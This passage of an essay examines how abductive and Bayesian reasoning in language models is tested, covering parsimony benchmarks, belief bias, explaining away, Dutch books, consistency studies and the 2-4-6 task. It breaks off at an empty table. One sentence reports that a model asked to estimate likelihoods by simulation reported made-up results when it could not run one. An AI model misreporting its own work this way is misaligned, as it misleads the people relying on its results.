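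An early attempt to measure virtues in models' explanations has the same weakness. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, used questions with two possible answers, such as two possible causes of an event. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models wrote an explanation for each answer as a series of if-then statements. A program called IBE-Eval then scored the explanations on four features:

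- Consistency: whether a logic program could derive the answer from the statements.
- Parsimony: how many steps the derivation took, and how many nouns the explanation added to those in the question and answer.
- Coherence: how strongly each "if" supported its "then". This is coherence within the explanation, not with background knowledge.
- Uncertainty: how much hedging the explanation contained.

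IBE-Eval combined these scores and picked the explanation for the right answer up to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and at least 90% for people. Consistency alone did little better than guessing (51% to 55%), because the models wrote equally consistent explanations for wrong answers. Explanations of wrong answers took about 6% more steps and introduced about 10% more new nouns. Hedging was the best predictor and was more common in explanations of wrong answers.

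The main problem is that IBE-Eval, rather than the models, compared the explanations, so the results show only that the models explained right answers more briefly and confidently. We would expect the same if the right answers were the familiar ones, since it takes fewer words to connect a cause with its usual effect. The models are long out of date, but testing newer ones in the same way would not solve this problem. AbductionBench, a much larger set of tests by Salimi and colleagues, doesn't help because it marks free-form explanations only as right or wrong.

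A better test would hold frequency fixed and vary one virtue at a time. It could start from Lombrozo's aliens. Suppose 50 of the 750 aliens have a disease that causes both symptoms, 197 have a disease that causes only the first, and 190 have a disease that causes only the second. If the diseases are independent, about 50 aliens (197 × 190 / 750) have both single-symptom diseases. The one-disease and two-disease explanations are then about equally probable, and they differ mainly in the number of causes.

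Treda probably appears in models' training text, so the tester should replace the disease names with random strings and swap the strings between versions. The answers should be single letters, because naming one disease takes fewer words than naming two and a model might favour short answers. If the model still chose the single disease much more than half the time, the frequency of particular diseases in its training text couldn't be the reason. It might still be applying a general preference learned from medical writing, which often advises looking for one diagnosis that explains all the symptoms.

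A further version could test whether the model keeps that preference when the disease frequencies count against it. The prompt would state that 73 aliens have both single-symptom diseases and 50 have the disease that causes both symptoms. Most of Lombrozo's students chose the pair when given those numbers, and the model should too. To test scope, the prompt could describe two equally common diseases, one that would explain three of the alien's four symptoms and another that would explain only two.

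### Parsimony in invented worlds

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, go further and invent the whole world that the model reasons about. A program creates each problem in four steps:

1. It builds a tree of invented concepts, in which each concept is a kind of the one above it, and gives the concepts members and properties. The result is a set of facts such as "every sorple is a dropant", "David is a sorple" and "dalpists are brown".
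2. It hides some of the facts. These are the hypotheses the model has to find.
3. For each hidden fact, it generates about three observations that the fact would explain.
4. It writes out the remaining facts and the observations in English.

The model then has to propose hypotheses that explain all the observations. Sun and Saparov call some of the problems abductive. For example, if dalpists are brown, rainy and liquid, and Jerry is all of these, Jerry may be a dalpist. Other problems involve generalising from cases, which they call induction. They include both kinds because a general rule can also explain the cases that fall under it.

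Sun and Saparov call an answer weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it also matches the hidden facts exactly. They give each set of hypotheses H a quality score as well:

q(H) = (Σ n(h) / |H|) ÷ (Σ n(h\*) / |H\*|).

Here n(h) is the number of times hypothesis h appears in the proofs of the observations, |H| is the number of hypotheses in the model's set H, and H\* is the set of hidden facts. The score is the average number of appearances per hypothesis in H divided by the average per fact in H\*. It is zero if H leaves any observation unexplained.

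One of their problems, slightly shortened, shows how this works. Every sorple is a dropant, every dropant is a gomper, and every thorpin is a gomper. David and Brian are sorples, and Angela is a gomper. The observations are that David, Brian and Angela are all rainy. The hidden fact is that every gomper is rainy. It explains why David is rainy, because David is a sorple, therefore a dropant, and therefore a gomper. The same reasoning covers Brian, and Angela is a gomper already. The hidden fact therefore has three uses. Here is how some possible answers score:

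| Proposed hypotheses | Uses | Average | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gomper is rainy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Every gomper is rainy; every dropant is rainy | 3 + 2 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Every sorple is rainy; Angela is rainy | 2 + 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| David is rainy; Brian is rainy; Angela is rainy | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Every sorple is rainy | Angela unexplained | none | 0 |

Only the single general hypothesis is strongly correct, but every answer except the last is weakly correct. This includes the answer that only repeats the three observations, even though "Angela is rainy" doesn't explain why Angela is rainy. Weak accuracy can therefore overstate how often a model has explained anything.

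Unlike the list of observations, the general hypothesis also predicts that thorpins are rainy, although nobody has observed one. This makes the hypothesis more useful but also riskier, because it could be false even though all three observations are true. It is the right answer here because the program generated the observations from a hidden general fact. Sun and Saparov's Bayesian justification for their score assumes that theories with fewer axioms are more probable. So the test shows whether models find simple hypotheses in worlds where those hypotheses are true, but it provides no evidence about how often the real world is like that.

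Sun and Saparov tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3. With one hidden fact and the smallest trees, the models were generally right more than 80% of the time. With several hidden facts, accuracy fell quickly as the trees grew. Going from height 1 to height 2 raised the average number of stated facts from 9 to 14 and hidden facts only from 3.0 to 3.5, but accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for most models. At height 4, with about 47 stated facts and 6.6 hidden ones, the models explained all the observations at least 20% of the time but rarely found the simplest set of hypotheses. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B at every height. On small trees they often explained nearly all the observations, but their strong accuracy was lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

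The most common mistake at every height was adding correct but unnecessary hypotheses, like "every dropant is rainy" in the table. Models also repeated observations as hypotheses, reversed the direction of a rule (proposing that all mammals are cats when the hidden fact was that all cats are mammals), and mentioned things that weren't in the problem.

Because the concepts are invented, the model can't recall the answer, but it could still fill in a template. In the smallest worlds, it only has to notice that three dalpists share a property and write that all dalpists have it. In a taller tree, it has to find a concept that covers all three individuals, who may be several levels below it. Eight worked examples from trees of the same height improved strong accuracy at heights 3 and 4, while examples from the smallest trees made no significant difference. This suggests that what works in small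 worlds doesn't carry over to larger ones. However, a model that understood the task might also fail to keep track of 47 facts.

Sun and Saparov conclude that current models don't match human-level parsimony, but they didn't ask any people to solve the problems, and people might do no better. They asked three people with graduate degrees to choose the best of three answers to each of 100 questions. The answer that most of them preferred had the highest quality score 79% of the time, while a rule based on length picked that answer 51% of the time. This is good evidence that the score reflects what people value in an explanation, but choosing from three answers is much easier than writing one.

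### When background beliefs get in the way

Tests that use invented concepts can't show how a model uses background knowledge, because it has none about them. In tests of deduction, background knowledge often misleads people. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives this example: anything with an engine needs oil, and cars need oil, so cars must have engines. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since something without an engine might need oil too. People tend to accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, an effect called belief bias.

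The same argument is reasonable as an abduction, because having an engine would explain why cars need oil, and the fact that cars do have engines is a good reason to prefer that explanation. Letting prior beliefs influence the conclusion can therefore be good practice in abduction, even though it can be an error in deduction.

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests models for belief bias using 216 abductive problems. Each problem gives a rule, such as "all things that were in the bag are white", and an observation, such as "these balls are white". The model chooses whether the best explanation is that the balls were in the bag, that they weren't, or neither. The study varies the believability of the rule, not of the conclusion. The rule agrees with common sense in 66 problems, conflicts with it in 66 ("all things that are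 made in the sweet restaurant are spicy"), and does neither in 84.

Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 47.0% of the problems right when the rule was believable and 34.8% when it conflicted with common sense. The gap was between 5 and 15 percentage points for all four models tested. This looks like an error, since the task was to reason from the rule as given. But Abe and colleagues didn't test people, so the experiment can't show whether the models were swayed as much as people are. With eight worked examples, Llama 3 70B got 75.5% right overall, and its gap shrank to 1.5 points.

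A more basic failure appeared in the 108 problems where the right answer was "neither". Suppose the rule is instead that all white things were in the bag, and the balls are white. It follows that the balls were in the bag, but under this rule that doesn't explain why they are white. GPT-4 chose the deductive conclusion in every problem of this form, and without worked examples it got none of the 108 right. It picked what followed from the observation, though the task was to find what would explain it. However, the models could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought.

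All four models are also old. Poddar and colleagues tested fourteen newer ones on 160 deductive arguments and measured how much their accuracy differed between arguments where logic and belief agreed and arguments where they conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for the best models and as much as 46.9 points for a weak one. The strongest models show almost none of this bias in deduction. For abduction, we would also want to know whether they still use background knowledge where they should.

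A single problem could test for both belief bias and association. The tester tells a model to accept that everything from the cake shop is spicy and that everything from the curry house is spicy, then asks it to explain why some cakes are spicy. Belief bias favours the curry house because its rule is much easier to believe, and association favours it because "spicy" goes with "curry". But both rules would explain the spice equally well, and cakes usually come from cake shops, so the cake shop is the better explanation. If the tester changes the cakes to samosas, the model should switch to the curry house.

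## Weighing explanations by probability

The cake shop is the better explanation of the spicy cakes only because of where cakes usually come from. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a background frequency like this with how strongly a hypothesis leads one to expect the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before considering E. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of E if H is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of H after considering E.

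*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without it. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer will test positive, and so will 99 of the 990 without it. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8 / (8 + 99), or about 7%. Many people, including physicians, answer 80%, which is the likelihood rather than the posterior. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

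The example also shows that the most probable hypothesis may not explain the evidence. According to *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013), most early work on explanation in Bayesian networks defined the best explanation as the most probable state of the world given the evidence. By that definition, the best explanation of the woman's positive test includes her being healthy. Her doctor may be right to believe that she is healthy, but her health doesn't explain the positive result.

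Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed a separate measure of explanatory power in 2011. The power of a hypothesis h to explain evidence e is

[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)],

which runs from −1 to 1. Cancer has a probability of 7.5% after a positive test and 0.2% after a negative one, so it scores 0.94. Good health has probabilities of 92.5% and 99.8%, so it scores −0.04. The measure captures Peirce's idea that an explanation makes a surprising fact less surprising: only 11% of all the women test positive, but 80% of those with cancer do. Anyone who simply believed the hypothesis with the highest score would be neglecting base rates. The formula also can't distinguish explanation from association. A falling barometer would score well as an explanation of a storm, so someone has to judge first that h is the kind of thing that could explain e.

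### Where explanation enters

Bayes' rule contains no term for explanation and takes the priors as given. Mainstream Bayesians accept any priors that obey the axioms of probability. Lipton proposed that Bayesians should use explanatory considerations to set their priors and any likelihoods that don't follow from the hypothesis itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the awkward case of someone who thinks explanation has nothing to do with truth, but happens to give the best explanation an even higher prior than Lipton's followers do. It is unclear what this person ought to change.

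In 2009, Jonathan Weisberg gave explanation a more definite role in setting priors. Some Bayesians hold that competing hypotheses should get equal priors unless there is a reason to favour one. But these priors depend on how we divide the possibilities. If the possible explanations for a wet lawn are "rain" and "no rain", rain gets 1/2. If they are "rain", "sprinkler" and "dew", it gets 1/3. Weisberg suggested that explanatory considerations favour some divisions over others, and that we could average the priors from the good divisions, giving better ones more weight. Nobody has worked out how to set those weights. The problem of the bad lot also recurs, because the list of good divisions may be short only because people have overlooked others.

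Samir Okasha made a more modest proposal in 2000, which Lipton and Dellsén later developed in different ways. On this view, explanatory considerations are a rule of thumb for estimating priors and likelihoods that nobody has measured. A mechanic may have no statistics on how often a car with an empty tank turns over normally and then fails to start, but can work out that it nearly always would, because the starter motor runs off the battery. Some Bayesians would reply that we shouldn't apply Bayes' rule at all if we can't determine the probabilities and can't expect further evidence to correct them.

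William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that explanation isn't evidence. Let O be an observation, and let X be the proposition that H would explain O if both were true. They claimed that

P(H | O and X) = P(H | O).

In other words, once we know O, learning that H would explain it should not change the probability of H. Suppose records show that 80% of patients with a certain lung disease had smoked heavily. The probability that a new patient smoked heavily is then 0.8, and it stays 0.8 whether researchers discover that smoking causes the disease or that some gene causes both. Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied in 2014 that knowing the explanation can make a probability more resilient even without changing it. A doctor who knows how smoke damages lungs has less reason to abandon the 0.8 after a few unusual cases.

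Roche and Sober's equation is convincing in the smoking case because the records already supply P(H | O). Without records, the only way to estimate the likelihood may be to work out whether H would lead to O, so learning that it would can change the estimate. Their disagreement with Okasha is therefore narrower than it appears. In tests of language models, a correct answer is better evidence of abduction when nobody has recorded the frequency, because a model that has absorbed a well-documented frequency can give the right probability without explaining anything.

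### A bonus for the better explanation

Igor Douven's proposal lets explanation change the posterior directly. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns. In one, 60% of the balls are black, and in the other, 40% are. They draw a ball from the chosen urn, and it is black. In 100 repetitions, we would expect about 30 black balls from the first urn and 20 from the second, so Bayes' rule gives the mostly black urn a probability of 30/50, or 0.60. Douven's rule adds a bonus for the hypothesis that explains the draw better. If the bonus is 0.1, the probability of the mostly black urn becomes

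(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

*Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019) treats Bayes' rule and Douven's as members of one family. Each rule multiplies the prior by some measure of how well the evidence supports the hypothesis, and Bayes' rule uses the likelihood as that measure. In the urn example, the bonus has the same effect as pretending that 80% of the balls in the mostly black urn are black.

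Van Fraassen objected that a rule of this kind faces a dilemma. If it always agrees with Bayes' rule, it is redundant. If it doesn't, it can lead someone to accept a set of bets that lose money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. The argument for the second half comes from David Lewis. Here is how a bookmaker could exploit someone who plans to use the bonus:

1. Before the draw, the reasoner sells the bookmaker a ticket for £60. It pays £100 if the urn is the mostly black one, but they will cancel the sale if the ball is white. The reasoner considers this fair, because the probability of that urn given a black ball is 0.60.
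2. The reasoner also bets £3.33 at even odds that the ball will be black. This is fair too, since half of all draws are black.
3. If the ball is black, the reasoner's probability rises to 0.67, so they now consider £66.67 a fair price for an identical ticket and buy one from the bookmaker.

The reasoner loses £3.33 whether the ball is black or white. If it is black, the two tickets cancel out, and the reasoner has lost £6.67 by selling low and buying high but has won back £3.33. If it is white, there are no tickets and the reasoner loses the £3.33 bet.

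Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a benefit elsewhere might outweigh such a loss. Douven and others have found that a rule with a bonus can give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes' rule does. Suppose the person drawing from the urn returns each ball before drawing the next, and every ball drawn is black. The probability that the urn is the mostly black one passes 0.9 after six draws under Bayes' rule and after four with the bonus. That would help someone who has to act quickly, but if the black balls come from the other urn, the bonus also leads to the wrong conclusion sooner.

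Douven also argued in 1999 that we can't judge a rule for changing probabilities in isolation, because whether someone accepts a losing set of bets also depends on their rules for making decisions. Douven described a consistent package of rules that includes a probabilistic form of abduction. This package may keep the reasoner from accepting losing bets, but 0.67 is still wrong in the urn example. In the long run, 60% of the black balls will come from the mostly black urn, so anyone who uses the bonus will be overconfident. Douven's rule is easier to defend where nobody knows the likelihoods, or where an early decision matters more than an exact probability.

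### Explaining away

Explaining away follows from Bayes' rule without any bonus. Suppose that on any night the probability of rain is 0.1, the probability that the sprinkler runs is also 0.1, and the two are independent. Either is enough to wet the lawn, and nothing else ever does. This is what we would expect over 100 mornings:

| | Sprinkler ran | Sprinkler did not run |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 wet | 9 wet |
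| No rain | 9 wet | 81 dry |

The lawn is wet on 19 mornings, and it rained before 10 of them. The probability of rain given a wet lawn is therefore

0.1 / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53.

The same is true of the sprinkler. Now suppose we learn that the sprinkler ran. That leaves 10 mornings, and it rained before only one of them, so the probability of rain falls to 0.1. This is the prior probability of rain, because the sprinkler always wets the lawn, so once we know it ran, the wet lawn is no longer evidence of rain.

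*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) adds the condition that the causes must be able to substitute for each other. If a sprinkler works only when its timer is on and its tap is open, finding the timer on is no reason to doubt that the tap was open.

*Counting Clues* (2025) describes a program that diagnoses illnesses by matching cues to causes. It picks out the medical concepts in a question, looks up how often each appears with each possible diagnosis in a huge collection of text, and combines the counts in a formula that treats the concepts as independent. On a set of diagnosis questions, the program got 52.7% right, while OLMo Instruct 7B, a small language model, got 54.9%. A model's score on questions like these is therefore poor evidence that it does more than match cues.

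If such a program had perfect counts for the lawn, it would start with the right answer, 0.53. When it was then told that the sprinkler had run, the correct answer would fall to 0.1, but its estimate would stay at 0.53 because sprinklers run equally often with and without rain. If sprinklers appeared in its text twice as often with rain as without it, the estimate would rise to 0.69.

### How models handle two causes

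Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, found the cue-matcher's pattern in two of the four models they tested. One of their problems states that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Given that mobility and urbanisation are both high, for example, the model estimates how likely it is that interest in religion is low. GPT-4o explained away the most, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the 48 undergraduates who answered the same problems. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did the opposite and rated one cause as more likely when the other was present.

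GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro also linked the causes when they knew nothing about the effect. They judged low interest in religion more likely in an urbanised society, although nothing in the problem connected the two. The students made the same mistake to a lesser degree. So people also rely on association here, but unlike the two models, the students lowered their estimates when they should have.

In their later study of more than twenty models, Dettki and colleagues found that most treated the causes as independent when the effect was unknown, though less reliably when the prompt contained irrelevant text. The researchers then checked whether each model's answers to the eleven questions fitted a single causal formula:

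P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

In the formula, C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. The formula was fitted to ten of a model's answers and then used to predict the eleventh. For several models, these predictions were at least about as accurate as they were for people, and they usually improved when the model used a chain of thought. Answers based on separate links between cues and causes would be unlikely to fit one small causal model this well.

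The problems give no frequencies, so they have no exact right answers, and the students' weak explaining away may have been partly reasonable. If something else also wets the lawn one morning in ten, the probability of rain given a wet lawn is 0.37 instead of 0.53, so it falls less when we learn that the sprinkler ran. A student who allows for such unmentioned causes should explain away less than a model that doesn't.

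Most newer models have avoided the typical human mistakes on problems with two causes, although Koralus (2023) suggested in *Humans in Humans Out* that more advanced models might make more human-like mistakes, because they learn from human text. That paper tested three generations of GPT models on 61 problems and compared their answers with those predicted by a theory of human reasoning, including fallacious ones. The answers matched for 59% of the problems with GPT-3, 77% with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4.

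### Base rates

According to *CogBias* (2026), a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Both people and models make this mistake less often when a problem is stated in whole numbers, as in the screening example with 1,000 women.

*DIAG* (2026) gives an example of the error from a model in training. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's products and machine B makes 40%. Their defect rates are 5% and 3%. Asked for the probability that a defective product came from machine A, the model compared only the defect rates and answered 5/8. The right answer is 5/7, because

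(0.6 × 5) / (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3) = 3 / 4.2.

The model then checked its answer by noting that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to one. This doesn't show that the answer is right, because the shares of any whole add up to one. The error here is small, so the follow-up question has machine A make only 1% of the products. Anyone who ignores the base rate will still answer 62.5%, but the right answer is now about 1.7%.

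Machine A has a higher defect rate than machine B, so in one sense the model picked the better explanation but ignored how common it was. Base-rate neglect is an error in weighing explanations rather than a failure to weigh them. A model that only retrieved the most common source would tend to make the opposite mistake and name machine B in the follow-up regardless of the defect rates.

A chain of thought may show whether the model considered the base rate. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) has a language model mark each place where a chain of thought uses prior information about how common something is, excluding plain facts such as "the heart pumps blood". These marks help find omissions, but a model can mention a base rate that has no effect on its answer. Changing the rate, as in the follow-up about the factory, is a better test of whether the answer depends on it.

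### Consistency with Bayes' rule

Testers can also check whether a model's probabilities fit together, even when nobody knows the right ones. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with base models of up to about 15 billion weights. In one example, the speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers compared the two sides of this equation, using the probabilities the model gave to the words:

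log [P(E | Austen) / P(E | Shakespeare)] = log [P(Austen | E) / P(Shakespeare | E)] − log [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)]

The left side is how far the evidence should move the model, and the right side is how far it did. The correlation between them rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion weights. But all the models moved too little, and Qwen 2.5 moved on average only about half as far as it should have. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but suggest this may be because the sentences they used as evidence were much less probable than the names.

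Another approach is to ask a chat model for its probabilities. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's stated posterior with the one its stated prior implies, without assuming that either number corresponds to anything inside the model. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, made a similar comparison with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, both before and after being told that one of them had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery.

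Both models came close to Bayes' rule, as 294 people had, but the order of the questions affected the models' answers. The models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery, so the only consistent conclusion is that the person who operated is certainly the doctor. Claude drew that conclusion all 210 times when it had to give the percentages first, but its median answer was 95% when it gave them last. Claude seems to have used the likelihood more fully after writing it down. The order affected people too, but less.

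A consistent reasoner also can't expect new evidence to raise or lower a probability on average. If someone gives rain a probability of 0.53 before looking at the street, the probabilities they might give it afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average 0.53. Otherwise, they should change their estimate before looking. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which language models violated it on simple artificial data.

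The models in these experiments answered without much reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, measured the effect of reasoning. They built worlds containing eight classes of protein with made-up names and properties. The model received the prior for each class, the exact probabilities linking classes to experimental results, and the results so far. It then gave its posterior and chose the next experiment. Without reasoning, all five models soon diverged from Bayes' rule. By the end, they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner did when choosing its own experiments.

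With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B performed as well as the ideal reasoner. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. A harder version of the task has no formula for the likelihoods, so the model has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method needed but couldn't run one, and it reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and was nearly exact again.

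These worlds rule out recall, but they also leave little need for explanation. The prompt supplies all the hypotheses, priors and probabilities, so a model can succeed by calculating a posterior, without working out for itself how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true. Okasha thought explanation was needed for that step.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events. Unlike van Fraassen's, these require no change of mind. If someone gives two exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a bookmaker can sell them a ticket that pays £1 on each outcome, for £1.10 in total, and at most one ticket will pay out. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, they could make a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for nearly every combination of model and law of probability they tested. When they asked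 within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that newer models were much more consistent across conversations. In one problem, a pump has exactly one of three faults, so the probability that it fails within 30 days must equal the average of its probabilities under each fault, weighted by how likely each fault is. Potash asked for every number in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't adjust one answer to match another. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the averages implied by their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was about 4.5 times as inconsistent as GPT-6.1 Sol on Potash's scale. The prompts included records to reason from, such as an inspection log for the pump, which may also partly explain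 why the results were better than for open-ended forecasts.

Some of the inconsistency was only instability. For instance, rewording a question changed GLM 5.3's answers, but mostly not in any consistent direction, so asking several times and averaging would help. Gemini 3.8 Flash had inconsistencies that remained however Potash worded the question. In all seven models, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate. Writing more reasoning about a question didn't make a model's answers more consistent.

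Two models made a mistake that looks very much like association. The problem describes 300 batteries that were charged slowly or quickly. Most of the slowly charged batteries came from an older production line, and under slow charging these kept their capacity better than batteries from the newer line. Of the slowly charged batteries, 67.35% kept their capacity, but only 60.5% of all the batteries would have if every one had been charged slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35% when asked about charging every battery slowly, even though it had correctly answered all the questions needed to work out 60.5%. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. Each model did this only once, so it was a lapse and not a general inability.

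### People's explanatory bonus

None of these experiments tests whether models give better explanations the kind of bonus Douven proposed. In 2015, Douven and Schupbach tested this on people. An experimenter drew balls from one of two urns whose contents the participants knew. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the results so far and estimated the probability that the balls came from it. Their ratings helped predict their estimates even after the researchers controlled for the correct probabilities. In a later analysis, Douven found that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate. This is surprising if the bonus leads to overconfidence, but it would make sense if people otherwise change their minds too slowly.

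Nobody seems to have published a version of this experiment with language models. Giving the original to a strong reasoning model would probably reveal little, because the model would calculate the correct probability from the contents of the urns. A better version might describe one urn as "mostly black" and the other as "more mixed", so that the model had to judge the likelihoods. The tester should ask for ratings and probabilities in separate conversations, since rating the explanations first might change the probabilities, as the order of the questions did for Claude. The ratings would have to predict the probabilities better than the model's own stated priors and likelihoods did. Otherwise, the result would fit an ordinary Bayesian reasoner who rates an explanation higher when it makes the evidence more likely.

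### Whether failing Bayes' rule counts against abduction

Abduction doesn't require obeying Bayes' rule. The physicians who misread the screening test violated the rule, as did most of the students who explained away too weakly, but nobody concludes that they weren't reasoning abductively. A defender of Douven's rule would add that we should expect a reasoner who cares about explanation to sometimes depart from Bayes' rule. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fit together as probabilities.

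Following Bayes' rule doesn't prove that a model is reasoning abductively either. Probabilities calculated from a table of how often every combination of rain, sprinklers and wet lawns had occurred would satisfy the rule and show explaining away, even though the table doesn't represent the fact that rain wets lawns. The table would fail only on combinations it hadn't recorded. The results with random strings and invented proteins are therefore more informative than equally good results about familiar illnesses.

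The direction of an error is more informative than its size. Someone who learns that the sprinkler ran and lowers the probability of rain only from 0.53 to 0.43 has treated the sprinkler as a rival explanation but adjusted too little. The same is true of a model that makes half the correct adjustment. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro adjusted in the wrong direction, which is hard to explain as a weak version of the right inference but is what we would expect from learned associations. A single reversal could still be a lapse, like the one about the batteries, so a tester would need to see it across many problems with different names and stories.

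Comparisons with people should also look at how answers vary, not just at their average. If half of a group explained away fully and the other half not at all, their average would look like the timid reasoner's, though nobody in the group had reasoned that way. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 210 everyday inferences with no definite answer and asked 25 to 30 people how likely each conclusion was. People's answers varied a good deal, and none of the eight reasoning models reproduced that variation.

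## Testing an explanation and giving it up

People who disagree about how likely an explanation is can often settle the matter by gathering more evidence, because a good explanation has consequences beyond the facts that prompted it. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus wasn't following the orbit that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, one possible explanation was that the theory was false. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed another, that an unknown eighth planet was disturbing the orbit. Astronomers could look for such a planet, and they soon found Neptune. Leverrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody found the extra planet. Astronomers dropped the idea after Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the orbit without it.

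A language model could retrieve "an unseen planet" as the explanation in both cases. The right next step is harder to retrieve. The model should work out what else would be true if the planet existed, and give up the explanation if those predictions turn out to be false.

### One added fact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes an everyday example of giving up an explanation. Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship, but someone has just seen them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. Then we learn that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss. They may be combining the discussion with their exercise, so we can no longer infer that they are friends again, even though everything we knew before is still true.

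Philosophers call this kind of inference non-monotonic. In a monotonic inference, such as a deduction, adding premises never stops the conclusion from following. If everyone who jogs owns running shoes, and Tim jogs, then Tim owns running shoes, whatever else we learn about him. A new fact might make us doubt one of the premises, but the conclusion would still follow from them.

Induction is non-monotonic too, so a model that withdraws its conclusion about Tim and Harry hasn't necessarily reasoned abductively. It may have learned that people who discuss money together are often not friends. To help tell the difference, we could add a third fact: the two men settled all their business last month. This should make a reconciliation more likely, because business no longer explains why they are jogging together. A model that relied on the link between money and strained relations would instead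 judge a reconciliation even less likely, because the new fact also concerns money.

### Choosing the next test

In that example, someone else supplies the facts, but scientists usually have to decide what to look for. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that did this for yeast genetics in the 2000s. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

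The classic test of this skill in people is the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, heard whether each set fitted, and announced the rule when they felt ready. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two" and try sets such as 8, 10, 12. The rule is any three increasing numbers, so every set that matches their guess also fits the rule. Trying 1, 2, 3, which fits the rule but not the guess, would have shown that the guess was too narrow.

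Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Failing to Falsify* that 6 of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule on their first try, and 21 eventually did. Those who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. Preferring tests that fit one's guess is called confirmation bias.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven model set-ups a version of the task with new rules and up to 45 turns. One group of rules was "all prime", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". The numbers 79, 43, 31 fit all four, so they can't identify the rule in force. Testing 61, 17, 5 would add no information, since it also fits all four. If the model tested 8, 6, 4 instead, a yes would rule out both rules about primes and a no would rule out the other two. One more well-chosen set would then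 identify the rule. The models didn't receive the list of four, so they had to generate the rival rules before they could choose a test to separate them.

Success without any special instructions ranged from 6% for the smallest model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that broke their own guesses more often tended to succeed more often, as people had. However, three of the models ran both with and without a chain of thought, and their results don't fit this pattern:

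| Model | Success without chain of thought | Ratio of breaking to fitting tests | Success with chain of thought | Ratio of breaking to fitting tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
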